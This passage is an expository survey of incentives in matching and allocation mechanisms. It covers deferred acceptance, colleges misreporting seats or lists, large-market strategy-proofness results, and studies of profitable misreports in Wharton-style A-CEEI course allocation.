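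A lack of information can keep agents honest even then. Dasgupta and Mishra show that if an agent thinks every ranking by the others is equally likely, honesty is exactly optimal for her under the probabilistic serial rule, with any number of single-copy objects. In the market with three agents, agent 1 gained by lying because $a$ was more contested than $b$. Suppose she thinks the others are equally likely to have their original rankings or those rankings with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Then honesty gives her $a$ with probability 1/2 and $b$ with probability 5/24, and lying swaps these two probabilities. Her chance of $c$ is 7/24 either way, so lying only shifts probability from her favourite object to her second choice.

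This protection depends on her believing that all objects are equally popular. Dasgupta and Mishra also consider a stricter test, which requires honesty to be exactly optimal for every utility function under all i.i.d. distributions close to a given one. With four or more agents, no ordinally efficient and symmetric mechanism passes this test, whatever the given distribution.

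## Two-sided matching: colleges and hospitals that misreport to deferred acceptance

In a two-sided matching market, unlike in the assignment of dormitory rooms, both sides have preferences and submit rankings, so both can misreport. Economists usually describe such markets in terms of students, who each want one place, and colleges, which have one or more seats. The same model fits hospitals that hire newly qualified doctors.

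A matching is stable if everyone finds their partners acceptable and no student and college would both prefer to be matched with each other. Such a pair could ignore the official result and make their own arrangement. A college would want the student if it has an empty seat for her or has admitted someone it ranks lower. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, note that stable mechanisms have often succeeded in practice where unstable ones have failed.

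In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure that always finds a stable matching. The student-proposing version of deferred acceptance works as follows:

1. Each student applies to her first choice. Each college provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next college on her list. Each college compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
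3. Step 2 repeats until every rejected student has run out of colleges. Only then do the provisional places become final.

The result is stable because a student who prefers another college to her own has already applied there, and that college rejected her for students it ranks higher. Later applications can only improve the group a college is holding.

The mechanism is strategy-proof (SP) for students at every market size, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Alvin Roth (1982) proved. No place is final until the end, so a student loses nothing by applying to her favourite college first and being rejected. Her second choice still considers her on equal terms with students who applied there first. Under the Boston mechanism it would not, because each round's admissions are final. Colleges, however, can sometimes gain by misreporting.

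### Why no stable mechanism protects both sides

Roth also showed in 1982 that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is SP for everyone. An example with two students and two colleges with one seat each is enough to prove it. Ann prefers college X to college Y, and Ben prefers Y to X. College X prefers Ben, and Y prefers Ann. Both students get their first choices in one of the two stable matchings, and both colleges get theirs in the other.

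A stable mechanism has to choose one of the two stable matchings. If it gives the students their first choices, X can declare Ann unacceptable. In the only stable matching that remains, X gets Ben and Y gets Ann, so X gains. If the mechanism gives the colleges their first choices, Ann can gain in the same way by listing only X.

### A rejection that brings back a better student

Colleges with several seats have more ways to misreport. In an example from Kojima and Pathak, college $c_1$ has three seats and college $c_2$ has one.

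| Participant | Ranking |
|---|---|
| $c_1$ (three seats) | $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4, s_5$ |
| $c_2$ (one seat) | $s_3, s_2, s_1, s_4, s_5$ |
| Student $s_1$ | $c_2, c_1$ |
| Students $s_2, s_3, s_4, s_5$ | $c_1, c_2$ |

If everyone reports truthfully, $s_1$ applies to $c_2$ and the other four students apply to $c_1$, which keeps $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ and rejects $s_5$. Then $s_5$ applies to $c_2$ and is rejected because $c_2$ prefers $s_1$. The procedure ends with $s_5$ unmatched, and $s_1$, the student $c_1$ wants most, never applies to $c_1$.

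To compare the possible misreports, suppose $c_1$ values the five students at 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of its ranking.

| What $c_1$ reports | Students it gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | $s_2, s_3, s_4$ | 9 |
| The ranking $s_1, s_2, s_5, s_4, s_3$ | $s_1, s_2, s_5$ | 15 |
| Its true ranking without $s_3$ | $s_1, s_2, s_4$ | 16 |
| Two seats | $s_2, s_3$ | 7 |
| One seat | $s_1$ | 10 |

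Each profitable lie makes $c_1$ reject $s_3$, who then applies to $c_2$. Since $c_2$ prefers her to $s_1$, it rejects $s_1$, who applies to $c_1$. Economists call this sequence a rejection chain. If $c_1$ declares two seats, it rejects only $s_4$ and $s_5$. Neither can displace $s_1$ at $c_2$, so $c_1$ gains no better student and wastes a seat.

Declaring one seat benefits $c_1$ only because $s_1$ is worth more to it than the other three students together. Leaving out $s_3$ benefits $c_1$ whatever the values, because it exchanges $s_3$ for $s_1$. Kojima and Pathak prove that whatever a college can achieve by misstating its ranking, its number of seats or both, it can do at least as well by leaving some acceptable students off its list and reporting everything else truthfully. In the example, this reduces the number of reports $c_1$ needs to consider from 975 to 32.

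Schools hid seats under New York City's earlier, unstable mechanism. In 2004, the city's deputy chancellor of schools described how a school with 100 places for new pupils might declare only 40 and fill the other 60 itself.

Letting colleges make the offers wouldn't remove the problem. In the example, truthful reports would still produce the same matching, so the market has only one stable matching. But $c_1$ could still get $s_1$ in place of $s_3$ by leaving $s_3$ off its list. By contrast, when every college has a single seat, a participant who has the same partner in every stable matching cannot gain by misreporting. Much of the research on large markets therefore counts the participants who have more than one stable partner.

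### The American medical match

The National Resident Matching Program fills about 20,000 jobs for new doctors in the United States each year. In the mid-1990s, medical students suspected that its algorithm favoured hospitals and rewarded applicants who misreported their preferences. The program commissioned a new algorithm, in which applicants make the proposals. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the new algorithm and uses the preference lists from five past matches to estimate how many participants could have gained by misreporting.

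They could not test every possible lie, so they looked for gains from truncation, which means cutting a list off just above the partner one would otherwise get. They truncated all the lists on one side, restored those of participants who did no better, and repeated this until the group stopped shrinking. The results are upper limits, because some members of the final group gain from other people's truncations and not from their own. Roth and Peranson used a similar procedure for hospital programmes that offer fewer jobs than they have. Under the new algorithm, they found these limits:

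| Year | Applicants who could gain | Programmes that could gain by truncating lists | Programmes that could gain by offering fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| 1993 | 0 | 28 | 24 |
| 1994 | 2 | 27 | 16 |
| 1995 | 2 | 36 | 16 |
| 1996 | 9 | 18 | 32 |

Between 3,000 and 4,000 programmes take part, so no more than about 1 percent could have gained in either way. A further test cut the 1995 figure from 36 to 22. The medical match allows couples to apply together and links some jobs to others, so the theorem that students can't gain by misreporting doesn't strictly apply, and a few applicants may have been able to gain.

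These counts were computed as if the submitted lists were true preferences. If hospitals and applicants had already misreported as well as they could, few opportunities to gain by misreporting would remain in the data. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. Each had equal numbers of applicants and jobs, with no couples and no agreement about who was desirable. With more than 10,000 jobs and lists of 15, fewer than 0.1 percent of applicants got a different job when the other side proposed. With about 100 jobs and lists of ten, about 2 percent did. But when every applicant ranked every job in a market of 1,000, more than 90 percent did. A large market therefore made misreporting unhelpful only if applicants also listed a small fraction of the jobs.

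### Why rejection chains seldom return

In *Marriage, honesty, and stability*, Immorlica and Mahdian (2005) proved what the simulations suggested. In their one-to-one model, each participant on one side lists $k$ partners, drawn at random with more popular partners more likely to be drawn. Participants on the other side can rank all their potential partners in any order. With $k$ fixed, the expected share of participants with more than one stable partner goes to zero as the market grows, however unequal the popularities are.

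The proof follows a rejection chain. Suppose a college rejects its student. She applies to the next college on her list, which may reject someone else to take her, and so on. The chain stops when an application reaches a college with an empty seat or a student runs out of colleges. If $X$ colleges at least as popular as the first have empty seats, the probability that the chain returns to the first college before reaching any of them is at most

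$$\frac{1}{X+1}.$$

Short lists keep $X$ large. Suppose $n$ students each list three of $n$ equally popular colleges, and each college has one seat. The probability that no student lists a given college is about $(1-3/n)^n$, or 5 percent. With 1,000 colleges, about 50 go unlisted, and a chain returns with probability at most about 2 percent. With 10,000 colleges, about 500 go unlisted, and the bound falls to about 0.2 percent.

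For equally popular colleges, Immorlica and Mahdian prove that the expected number with more than one stable partner is at most $e^{k+1} + k^2$, where $k is the length of the preference lists, whatever the size of the market. This bound is about 64 for lists of three, but about 8.9 million for lists of 15. It is therefore too large to be useful for a market the size of the medical match, although very few participants in the simulations of that match had more than one stable partner.

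Kojima and Pathak extend the argument to colleges with several seats, for which having the same students in every stable matching is no longer enough. They call a growing sequence of markets regular if it meets four conditions:

- The length of students' lists stays fixed.
- No college has more than $\bar q$ seats, where $\bar q$ doesn't change as the market grows.
- The number of students is at most $\bar q$ times the number of colleges.
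- Every college finds every student acceptable.

Colleges may otherwise rank students in any way. Kojima and Pathak prove that, in a regular sequence, the expected share of colleges that can gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest goes to zero. The result covers false rankings, false seat counts and combinations of the two. A related result covers colleges that arrange to admit a student before the match.

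A college with $\bar q$ seats has at most $2^{\bar q}$ ways of choosing which of its students to reject, however many students the market has. Rejected students apply elsewhere and may displace others, who then apply elsewhere in turn. Kojima and Pathak show that the college cannot gain unless at least one of these chains of rejections brings it a new applicant. In a large regular market, many colleges have empty seats and accept anyone, so a chain almost always stops at one of them, and the first college loses a student without getting a replacement.

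Students' lists can also get longer, as long as their length grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of colleges. In New York City, students could list up to 12 of about 500 programmes, and about three quarters listed fewer than 12. The limit may affect the other quarter, because a student who wants to list more than 12 programmes can't submit her full ranking and may do better to leave out a popular programme that is likely to reject her.

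### When a few popular colleges can still gain

The theorem limits the share of colleges that can gain by misreporting, so a few colleges may still have a good chance of gaining however large the market is. Kojima and Pathak give an example with $n$ students and $n$ colleges. Each draw for a student's list gives college $c_1$ with probability 1/3, $c_2$ with probability 1/3, and one of the other $n-2$ colleges with probability 1/3, with repeated draws discarded. College $c_1$ ranks student $s_2$ first and $s_1$ second, while $c_2$ ranks $s_1$ first and $s_2$ second.

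The probability that $s_1$ ranks $c_1$ first and $c_2$ second is $\frac13 \times \frac12 = \frac16$. The probability that $s_2$ has the opposite ranking is also 1/6, so both happen with probability 1/36. These two students and two colleges are then in the same position as Ann, Ben, X and Y. If $c_1$ lists only $s_2$, it rejects $s_1$. Then $s_1$ takes the seat at $c_2$ from $s_2$, and $s_2$ applies to $c_1$.

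If $c_1$ lists only $s_2$ before it knows the students' rankings, it risks an empty seat, because $s_2$ may never apply. But if each college has one seat, $c_1$ never loses $s_2$ by listing only that student. Suppose $c_1$ values $s_2$ at 1 and everyone else at almost 0. The lie then raises its expected payoff by at least about 1/36 for every $n$. *Marriage, honesty, and stability* states that honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium under its assumptions, and Kojima and Pathak use this example to show that the claim is wrong.

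Chains return to $c_1$ because other colleges with empty seats are too unpopular to stop them. When $c_1$ rejects a student who ranked it first, her next application is as likely to go to $c_2$ as to the other $n-2$ colleges combined. Kojima and Pathak therefore add a condition called sufficient thickness. It concerns colleges whose popularity is within some fixed factor of the most popular college's and that appear on fewer lists than they have seats. The expected number of such colleges must grow without limit as the market grows. This happens, for example, if all colleges are equally popular.

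In a regular and sufficiently thick market, truthful reporting by all colleges is an approximate equilibrium. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, once the market is large enough, no college can raise its expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting if the others report truthfully. This is close to the approximate Bayes-Nash standard, since the colleges know the distribution of students' preferences but not their actual lists. The regularity and thickness conditions are hard to check in practice because they depend on how colleges' popularity would change as the market grew, and a real market has only one size.

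### Long lists and one extra hospital

Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, object that the short-list theorems depend on many participants going unmatched. Unless those participants are content to be unmatched, they should have submitted longer lists. Roth and Peranson attribute short lists to interviews, which take time and money, so applicants can't list every job they might accept. Still, it matters whether anyone would gain by misreporting if lists were long.

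Suppose there are $n$ doctors and $n$ hospitals with one job each, and everyone ranks all of the other side at random. Boris Pittel showed in 1989 that almost everyone has more than one stable partner when $n$ is large. Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2026), in *The Distribution of Envy in Matching Markets*, point out that deferred acceptance ends here as soon as every hospital has received a proposal. All the jobs are then full. If a hospital rejects its doctor, its job is the only vacancy, so the rejection chain almost always comes back to it.

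Ashlagi and colleagues find that adding a single hospital changes this. Their simulations give the following percentages of doctors with more than one stable partner:

| Doctors | Equal numbers | One extra hospital | Ten extra hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.3 | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 94.5 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 98.4 | 10.2 | 1.5 |

A rough calculation explains the middle row. With 1,000 doctors and one extra hospital, doctors get their sixth or seventh choice on average, so each hospital receives about 6.4 applications. If a hospital rejects its doctor, the chain is as likely to reach the empty hospital first as to return. If it returns, the new applicant has only about a $1/7.4$ chance of being better than all the earlier ones. If she isn't, the hospital rejects her too and the chain continues. Allowing for repeated returns, the hospital's chance of ending up with a better doctor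 is about 11 percent. With ten empty hospitals, the chain returns first only one time in eleven, and the same calculation gives a little under 2 percent.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the share of participants with more than one stable partner goes to zero as the market grows if the sizes of the two sides differ by at least one. They compare this result with a market of 100 identical sellers and 100 identical buyers, where any price between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value clears the market. Adding one seller drives the price down to cost. The market for nuts and bolts was also sensitive to whether its two sides were exactly balanced.

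Truthful reporting is therefore an approximate equilibrium for both sides under any stable mechanism. Before hospitals learn the other participants' rankings, they are all in the same position, so the probability that a given hospital has more than one stable partner equals the expected share of such hospitals. If that share is at most $\delta$ and no partner gives a hospital utility above $\bar u$, a hospital gains at most $\delta \bar u$ on average by misreporting.

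The theorem assumes that preferences are independent and that every partner is equally likely to be anyone's favourite. In simulations with correlated preferences, Ashlagi and colleagues found that many participants had several stable partners only when the two sides were equal in size and the correlation was low. Their simulations of colleges with two or five seats gave similar results. But a college with several seats can gain by misreporting even when there is only one stable matching, as $c_1$ did, so these simulations don't show whether colleges would report honestly.

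If the two sides are exactly equal in size, whether misreporting is profitable depends on how one measures the gain. With 1,000 on each side, hospitals get on average about their 137th choice when doctors propose and their seventh when hospitals propose. When doctors propose, a hospital that truncates its list at the right point can get the partner it would have had if hospitals proposed, provided everyone else is honest. Peter Coles and Ran Shorrer (2014) measure utility by rank and find that misreporting remains profitable. SangMok Lee's *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets* (2017) uses utilities with a fixed upper limit and allows correlated preferences. According to Ashlagi and colleagues, Lee shows that most participants in a large market cannot profit from misreporting.

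The two results are compatible because 130 places are a small part of a list of 1,000. If utility falls evenly from 1 for a hospital's first choice to 0 for its last, the average possible gain is about 0.13 in a market of 1,000. The gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\log n$, so it is still about 0.07 in a market of a million. It would fall to 0.01 only in a market with about $10^{43}$ participants on each side.

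### Cutoffs that act as prices

A market can also grow by adding students to a fixed list of colleges. Che and Tercieux note in *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* (2017) that the limit can then be modelled as a continuum. Eduardo Azevedo and Jacob Leshno developed such a model in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2016). Each student has a score at each college, and each college has a cutoff, the lowest score it will admit. A student goes to her favourite college among those whose cutoffs she meets.

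Cutoffs function like prices. If more students want a college than it has seats, raising its cutoff reduces demand until it equals the number of seats. A college that can't fill its seats has a cutoff of zero. Every stable matching corresponds to a set of market-clearing cutoffs, and every such set gives a stable matching.

Suppose half the students prefer college A and half prefer B. Scores at the two colleges are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each college has seats for 32 percent of the students. If both cutoffs are $p$, demand for A comes from students who prefer A and qualify there, and from students who prefer B but qualify only at A:

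$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\,p\,(1-p) = \tfrac12(1-p^2).$$

Setting this equal to 0.32 gives $p = 0.6$. The 36 percent of students who miss both cutoffs get no place.

Except in special cases, the continuum market has only one stable matching, and Ashlagi and colleagues report that the stable matchings of growing finite markets converge to it. This holds even when there are exactly as many students as seats. All the seats at a college rank students the same way, which leaves far less room for different stable matchings than if each seat had its own ranking.

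In this continuum, students are price-takers but colleges are not. Suppose A declares seats for only 28 percent of students. The market-clearing cutoff at A becomes about 0.653. The cutoff at B rises to about 0.613, because some of the students A turns away take places there. Some students who preferred B now miss its cutoff and come to A. In a market of 100,000 students, A gives up about 4,200 with scores just above 0.6 and gets about 220 new ones, whose scores average 0.83. Few colleges would want that trade. The proportions would be the same with a million students, because A would still have a large share of the seats. A college's influence shrinks only if the number of seats at other colleges grows relative to its own.

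Azevedo and Budish classify deferred acceptance as strategy-proof in the large (SP-L) when the list of types is fixed, using the fact that once tie-breaking numbers are drawn, no student envies another with a worse number. Che and Tercieux let the number of schools grow with the number of students, so the list of types isn't fixed. They propose a version of deferred acceptance in which students apply one at a time. Whenever a student reaches a set number of applications, the mechanism makes all provisional places final and starts a new stage. The outcome is more efficient, but the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof for students, because a student close to the limit may prefer to apply to a safer school before the stage ends. The probability of being in that position is of order $1/n$, so honest reporting is still an approximate equilibrium.

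### Infinitely many participants who still matter

An infinite market can have countably many students rather than a continuum. Each student then takes up a whole seat, so one student's report can still change other people's places. Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer (2020), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove that the stable mechanism most favourable to the proposing side remains SP for that side in such a market. The result for students therefore doesn't depend on the market being finite or on each student being too small to affect others.

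The usual proofs for finite markets rely on the rural hospitals theorem. In its one-to-one form, the theorem states that the same participants go unmatched in every stable matching. It is named after rural hospitals that struggle to fill their posts and could not fill more of them under another stable matching. Ravi Jagadeesan showed that the theorem fails in infinite markets.

For example, suppose student $s_i$ likes college $c_{i+1}$ best and $c_i$ next, and finds no other college acceptable. Each college has one seat, and college $c_i$ likes $s_i$ best and $s_{i-1}$ next. If every student gets her favourite, $s_1$ goes to $c_2$, $s_2$ goes to $c_3$ and so on, leaving $c_1$ empty. If every college gets its favourite, $s_1$ goes to $c_1$, $s_2$ goes to $c_2$ and so on, and no college is empty. Both matchings are stable. In a finite version with one more college than there are students, the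 second matching would not be stable, because it would leave the last college empty and the last student would prefer that college to her own.

Gonczarowski and colleagues do without the missing lemma by using the compactness theorem from logic. Under this theorem, infinitely many statements, each of finite length, can all be true together if every finite selection of them can. The researchers express the matching problem as statements about who is matched with whom. Each finite selection describes an ordinary finite market, where the standard theorems apply, and compactness extends the conclusion to the infinite market.

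## Course allocation: a large-market guarantee tested on real schools

A business-school student wants about five courses at once, and how much she values one can depend on which others she gets. Two courses may meet at the same hour, or one may be worth more when taken with another. Ranking individual courses therefore may not capture her preferences the way ranking colleges does for an applicant who wants one place. Schools rarely sell seats for money, so they need a mechanism that turns reported preferences into a full schedule for each student.

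The simplest strategy-proof (SP) method is random priority, with participants choosing whole schedules instead of single objects. An unlucky participant can then lose several good courses rather than one good object. Suppose 100 students want two courses each, and there are two popular courses and two dull ones, with 50 seats in each. The first 50 students take both popular courses and the last 50 get both dull ones, although the school could have given everyone one of each.

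Three theorems show how hard it is to do better without giving up SP. Szilvia Pápai proved in 2001 that a mechanism for assigning several objects to each person can be SP, efficient and non-bossy (nobody can change others' outcomes without changing her own) only if it is a sequential dictatorship. In such a mechanism, students take turns choosing their favourite schedule from the remaining seats, and each choice may determine who goes next. Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus also arrived at dictatorships in 2003, by requiring that no group could gain by misreporting together. John Hatfield showed in 2009 that dictatorships remain the only option when every student must receive a fixed number of courses.

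Schools have tried to spread popular courses more evenly through methods such as Harvard's draft, in which students pick one course at a time, and auctions in which students bid points. Students can gain by misreporting their preferences in both. In 2011, Eric Budish proposed a mechanism that aims for fairness and efficiency but gives up exact strategy-proofness.

### Prices and nearly equal budgets

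Budish's mechanism is called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI). It has four steps:

1. Students report their preferences over schedules.
2. The mechanism gives each student a budget of tokens, which have no use outside the mechanism. The budgets are random and nearly equal, but no two are the same.
3. A computer searches for course prices at which demand for each course approximately equals the number of seats.
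4. Each student receives the schedule she likes best among those she can afford.

Suppose Cara and Dan each need two courses, and each course has one seat. Both value negotiation at 10, venture capital at 8, accounting at 3 and statistics at 2. Cara's budget is 1.02 tokens and Dan's is 1.00. Negotiation costs 1.01 tokens, venture capital 0.90, accounting 0.05 and statistics 0.

| Schedule | Value to either student | Price |
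|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and venture capital | 18 | 1.91 |
| Negotiation and accounting | 13 | 1.06 |
| Negotiation and statistics | 12 | 1.01 |
| Venture capital and accounting | 11 | 0.95 |
| Venture capital and statistics | 10 | 0.90 |
| Accounting and statistics | 5 | 0.05 |

Cara buys negotiation and statistics, Dan buys venture capital and accounting, and every seat is full. Cara's schedule is worth 12 to her and Dan's is worth 11 to him. If Cara had chosen first in a dictatorship, the values would have been 18 and 5. Dan would still prefer Cara's schedule to his own, but not without the negotiation course. Budish proved that under A-CEEI, removing one course from the envied schedule is always enough to end the envy.

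The budgets have to differ slightly because two students with the same preferences and the same budget would demand the same schedule at any prices. Even with different budgets, there may be no prices that fill every course exactly, but Budish's theorem limits the errors. A course's error is the number of seats by which it is over- or undersubscribed, ignoring empty seats in free courses. With $M$ courses and at most $k$ courses per student, some set of prices keeps the sum of the squared errors to at most $kM/2$. This limit doesn't depend on the number of students, so the errors become a negligible share of all seats as courses get larger.

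A student who couldn't affect prices would have no reason to misreport, because her affordable schedules would form a fixed menu, as in Hammond's characterisation. A-CEEI is also envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB). No student envies anyone with a smaller budget, because she could have bought that person's schedule herself. Azevedo and Budish prove that EF-TB mechanisms are strategy-proof in the large (SP-L).

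In a finite market, a student's report can affect prices, but students can gain from misreporting only because they want several courses. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each student wanted only one, A-CEEI would give the same results as random priority, where the student with the largest budget chooses first. Random priority is strategy-proof in markets of every size.

### Course Match at Wharton

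In the autumn of 2013, the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, replaced its token auction with a version of A-CEEI called Course Match. The school had about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Course Match*. Students rated each course from 0 to 100 and could add or subtract points for pairs of courses. Second-year students received a base budget of 5,000 tokens plus a random supplement of at most about 80. Unspent tokens expired at the end of the semester, because students who could save them would have had a reason to understate their interest in that semester's courses.

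Wharton told students that they would receive the highest-ranked schedule they could afford once the prices were set. This accurately describes the last step of the mechanism but leaves out that students' own reports help determine the prices. Budish, Cachon and colleagues call A-CEEI strategy-proof because no individual can affect prices in a large market, but that is an argument for SP-L, not SP.

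Course Match also had to deal with clearing errors, because Wharton couldn't put more students in a room than the room had seats. After the price search, a second stage raised prices until no course exceeded its maximum capacity. This left empty seats in some popular courses. In a third stage, students took turns spending up to 10 percent more than their original budgets on courses that still had room. Budish, Cachon and colleagues state that the mechanism remains SP-L with this stage. A later paper, also coauthored by Budish and Abraham Othman, says nobody has established this.

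The results were more equal than under the auction. In the autumn of 2012, when the auction was still in use, 32 percent of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses, compared with 13 percent a year later. But checking whether students could gain by misreporting was impractical, because researchers would have had to repeat the whole allocation search for each misreport. The search for the spring 2014 semester ran for 48 hours on seven servers and solved 4.5 billion optimisation problems.

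### More preference types than students

That later paper, *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023), observes that the SP-L theorem guarantees very little for a school of realistic size, because its bound requires many more students than preference types.

A type in A-CEEI is a ranking of all possible schedules. If students choose two courses out of five, there are 10 schedules and $10!$, or about 3.6 million, ways to rank them. If they choose five out of 50, there are about 2.1 million schedules, and the number of rankings has roughly 12.5 million digits. The number of types is doubly exponential in the number of courses, because the number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of courses and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of schedules.

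A simpler reporting form reduces the number of types, but not nearly enough. Fifty ratings from 0 to 100 still allow about $10^{100}$ different reports. Random variation in other people's reports can hide the effect of a student's own report only if others might well have submitted the same one. In a school with 500 students, her report is probably unique.

None of this shows that students can gain by misreporting, since even a unique report may have almost no effect on prices. But the theorem can't settle the question for a market of this size. Direct analysis of the algorithm couldn't settle it either, because an A-CEEI is hard to compute and the practical search methods follow complicated paths. Budish, Gao and colleagues therefore looked for profitable misreports directly.

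### The search for profitable misreports

They first needed a faster algorithm. Theirs starts with all prices at zero, then repeatedly raises the prices of oversubscribed courses and lowers those of undersubscribed ones. At each step, it also searches for small changes to students' budgets that would reduce the clearing error. In their tests, initial budgets were random numbers between 1.01 and 1.03, and the algorithm could move each one up or down by at most 0.01. It found prices and budgets with no clearing error in every case they tried, and it solved the largest case in under an hour on a laptop.

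The budget changes make the algorithm fast, but they also create a new way to manipulate it. Under the original A-CEEI, chance alone determined a student's budget, but now it depends partly on what she and others report. To keep the mechanism SP-L, the researchers added the EF-TB constraint, which rules out budgets that would make a student envy someone whose initial budget was lower than hers.

The search for misreports used real student reports from three business schools, which the researchers call Small (about 150 students), Ivy Small (about 500) and Biz (about 500). Each had about 50 classes. For each student, a hill-climbing program started from her actual ratings and tried raising or lowering the rating of one course at a time, by factors from 2 to 16,000. It kept the change that helped her most and repeated this until no single change helped.

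With 50 courses, one round involves about 100 possible changes. The program estimated each change's value from only five simulated allocations, so even one round for one student required about 500 simulations. At Wharton's earlier pace of two days per allocation, that would have taken nearly three years.

Five simulations give a noisy estimate, so the researchers tested promising misreports again. Each had to show a statistically significant gain over 100 further runs and again over another 100. They also varied what the student knew. In one version, she knew everyone else's report but not the random budgets. In the other, she knew only what the student population was like, and the program drew the other students at random, with replacement, from the real ones. The second version is closer to the interim test in SP-L.

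The table shows how many students had a significant profitable misreport, with their average gain in utility in brackets. Economists already knew that the Harvard draft was manipulable, so it served as a check that the program could find profitable misreports.

| School | What the student knows | A-CEEI without EF-TB | A-CEEI with EF-TB | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Others' reports | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 66 (8.0%) |
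| Small | Population only | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy Small | Others' reports | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy Small | Population only | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 117 (20.7%) |
| Biz | Others' reports | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Biz | Population only | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

At two of the three schools, almost no students could gain by misreporting their preferences. At Ivy Small, up to 21 students, or about 4 percent, could gain without the EF-TB constraint. (The paper's text gives about 7 percent, which doesn't match its table.) The constraint reduced both the number of students who could gain and the size of their gains, but 11 could still gain about 5 percent on average while knowing only what the population was like. This version of the mechanism satisfies EF-TB, so it is SP-L.

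Budish, Gao and colleagues don't know why Ivy Small was different. They note that two of its courses were in such demand that their prices exceeded some students' budgets.

### A lie about a free course

To understand what the program had found, the researchers ran it again on simplified preferences, without timetable conflicts or degree requirements. One of the profitable misreports was simple, but the researchers had not predicted it in more than a year of studying the algorithm.

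Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course, which Alice values at 8. She values an independent study with her adviser at 10 and would like to take both. Independent study has unlimited places, so its price is zero. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is low-priced but already full.

If Bob doesn't get the computing seat, he will buy economics and oversubscribe it. The algorithm can avoid this clearing error by giving Bob a larger budget than Alice, so that he buys the computing seat and she gets only the independent study. The EF-TB constraint permits this even if Alice's initial budget was higher, because she values her independent study at 10 and Bob's computing seat at 8, and so doesn't envy him.

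Now suppose Alice reports that she prefers computing to independent study. According to her report, she would envy Bob if he got the computing seat. Whenever her initial budget is higher than his, the constraint stops the algorithm from setting it below his, so she has a better chance of getting computing. She still gets the independent study, because it is free. If the lie wins her the seat half the time, the average value of her schedule rises from 10 to 14.

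Lowering the rating of a free course with unlimited places never hurts Alice, so she needs to know very little about other students to try it. The lie works because of the constraint that the researchers had added to prevent manipulation, but other lies work without it. If Bob wanted only computing, he could name economics as a false second choice, and the algorithm would favour him for the computing seat to keep him out of the full course. He would need to know that economics was likely to be low-priced and full, and he could estimate at least its price from past prices.

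The researchers' repair, contested EF-TB, changes what counts as envy. It compares Alice's schedule with the best one she could put together from Bob's courses and any free courses. Formally, if student $i$ had a higher initial budget than student $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their schedules, then

$$u_i(a_i) \;\ge\; u_i(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq a_j \cup \{\text{courses with price } 0\}.$$

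Computing and independent study together are worth 18 to Alice, but she gets only 10. The new constraint therefore protects her whenever her initial budget is higher than Bob's, and she doesn't need to lie about the free course.

The original A-CEEI satisfies this condition automatically because it never changes students' budgets, so a student with a larger budget than Bob's can afford all of his courses plus any free ones. Once the algorithm could adjust budgets, the condition was no longer guaranteed, and ordinary EF-TB restored only part of that guarantee.

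With contested EF-TB, the program found one profitable misreport at Small and one at Ivy Small, worth 0.04 and 0.02 percent. Both required knowing everyone else's report. It found none at Biz, and none at any school when the student knew only the population. Both kinds of EF-TB imply SP-L, so the large-market theorem doesn't distinguish between them. At Ivy Small, however, 15 students could gain under the other version, compared with one under contested EF-TB.

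### Limits of the test

The search treated the students' submitted ratings as their true preferences, as Roth and Peranson did with the lists from the medical match, so earlier misreporting could have distorted its results. It also tried only simple misreports, and a student might think of a more complicated one. With five simulations per estimate, it could easily have missed a small gain. On the other hand, the program had more information than any real student would.

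Three schools with at most 500 students are a small sample, especially since the results differed widely between them. Budish, Gao and colleagues also cite a study by Mason Wright and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik in which 17 students ranked each other as teammates. In that study, an adapted A-CEEI was easier to manipulate than an adapted draft.

The researchers could not test the original A-CEEI, which sets budgets entirely at random, because its algorithm was too slow. They suspect that students could sometimes manipulate it through prices. Suppose Alice wants only computing, while Bob wants economics first and computing second. If Alice adds economics to her list, she may raise its price slightly, and Bob may then be unable to afford both courses. A trader in a small exchange economy has the same kind of influence on prices.

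Budish and Othman disclose that they are founding directors of Cognomos, which sells course-allocation software using this technology. Cognomos also supplied the data.

### Rounding the reports

A designer can also reduce a student's influence by making the prices less sensitive to reports. Nguyen and colleagues do this to achieve uniform strategy-proofness. Their mechanism makes some random choices of its own, and the standard requires that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a market size beyond which

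$$\Pr(\text{no student can gain by any misreport}) \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon,$$

whatever preferences the students have. The probability concerns only the mechanism's random choices.

The mechanism counts how many students report each type, rounds each count up to the next line on a grid, and computes prices from the rounded counts. It chooses the position of the first line for each type at random. With 10,000 students of two types, for example, the grid lines might be 200 apart.

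| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 6,020 | 3,980 | 10,000 |
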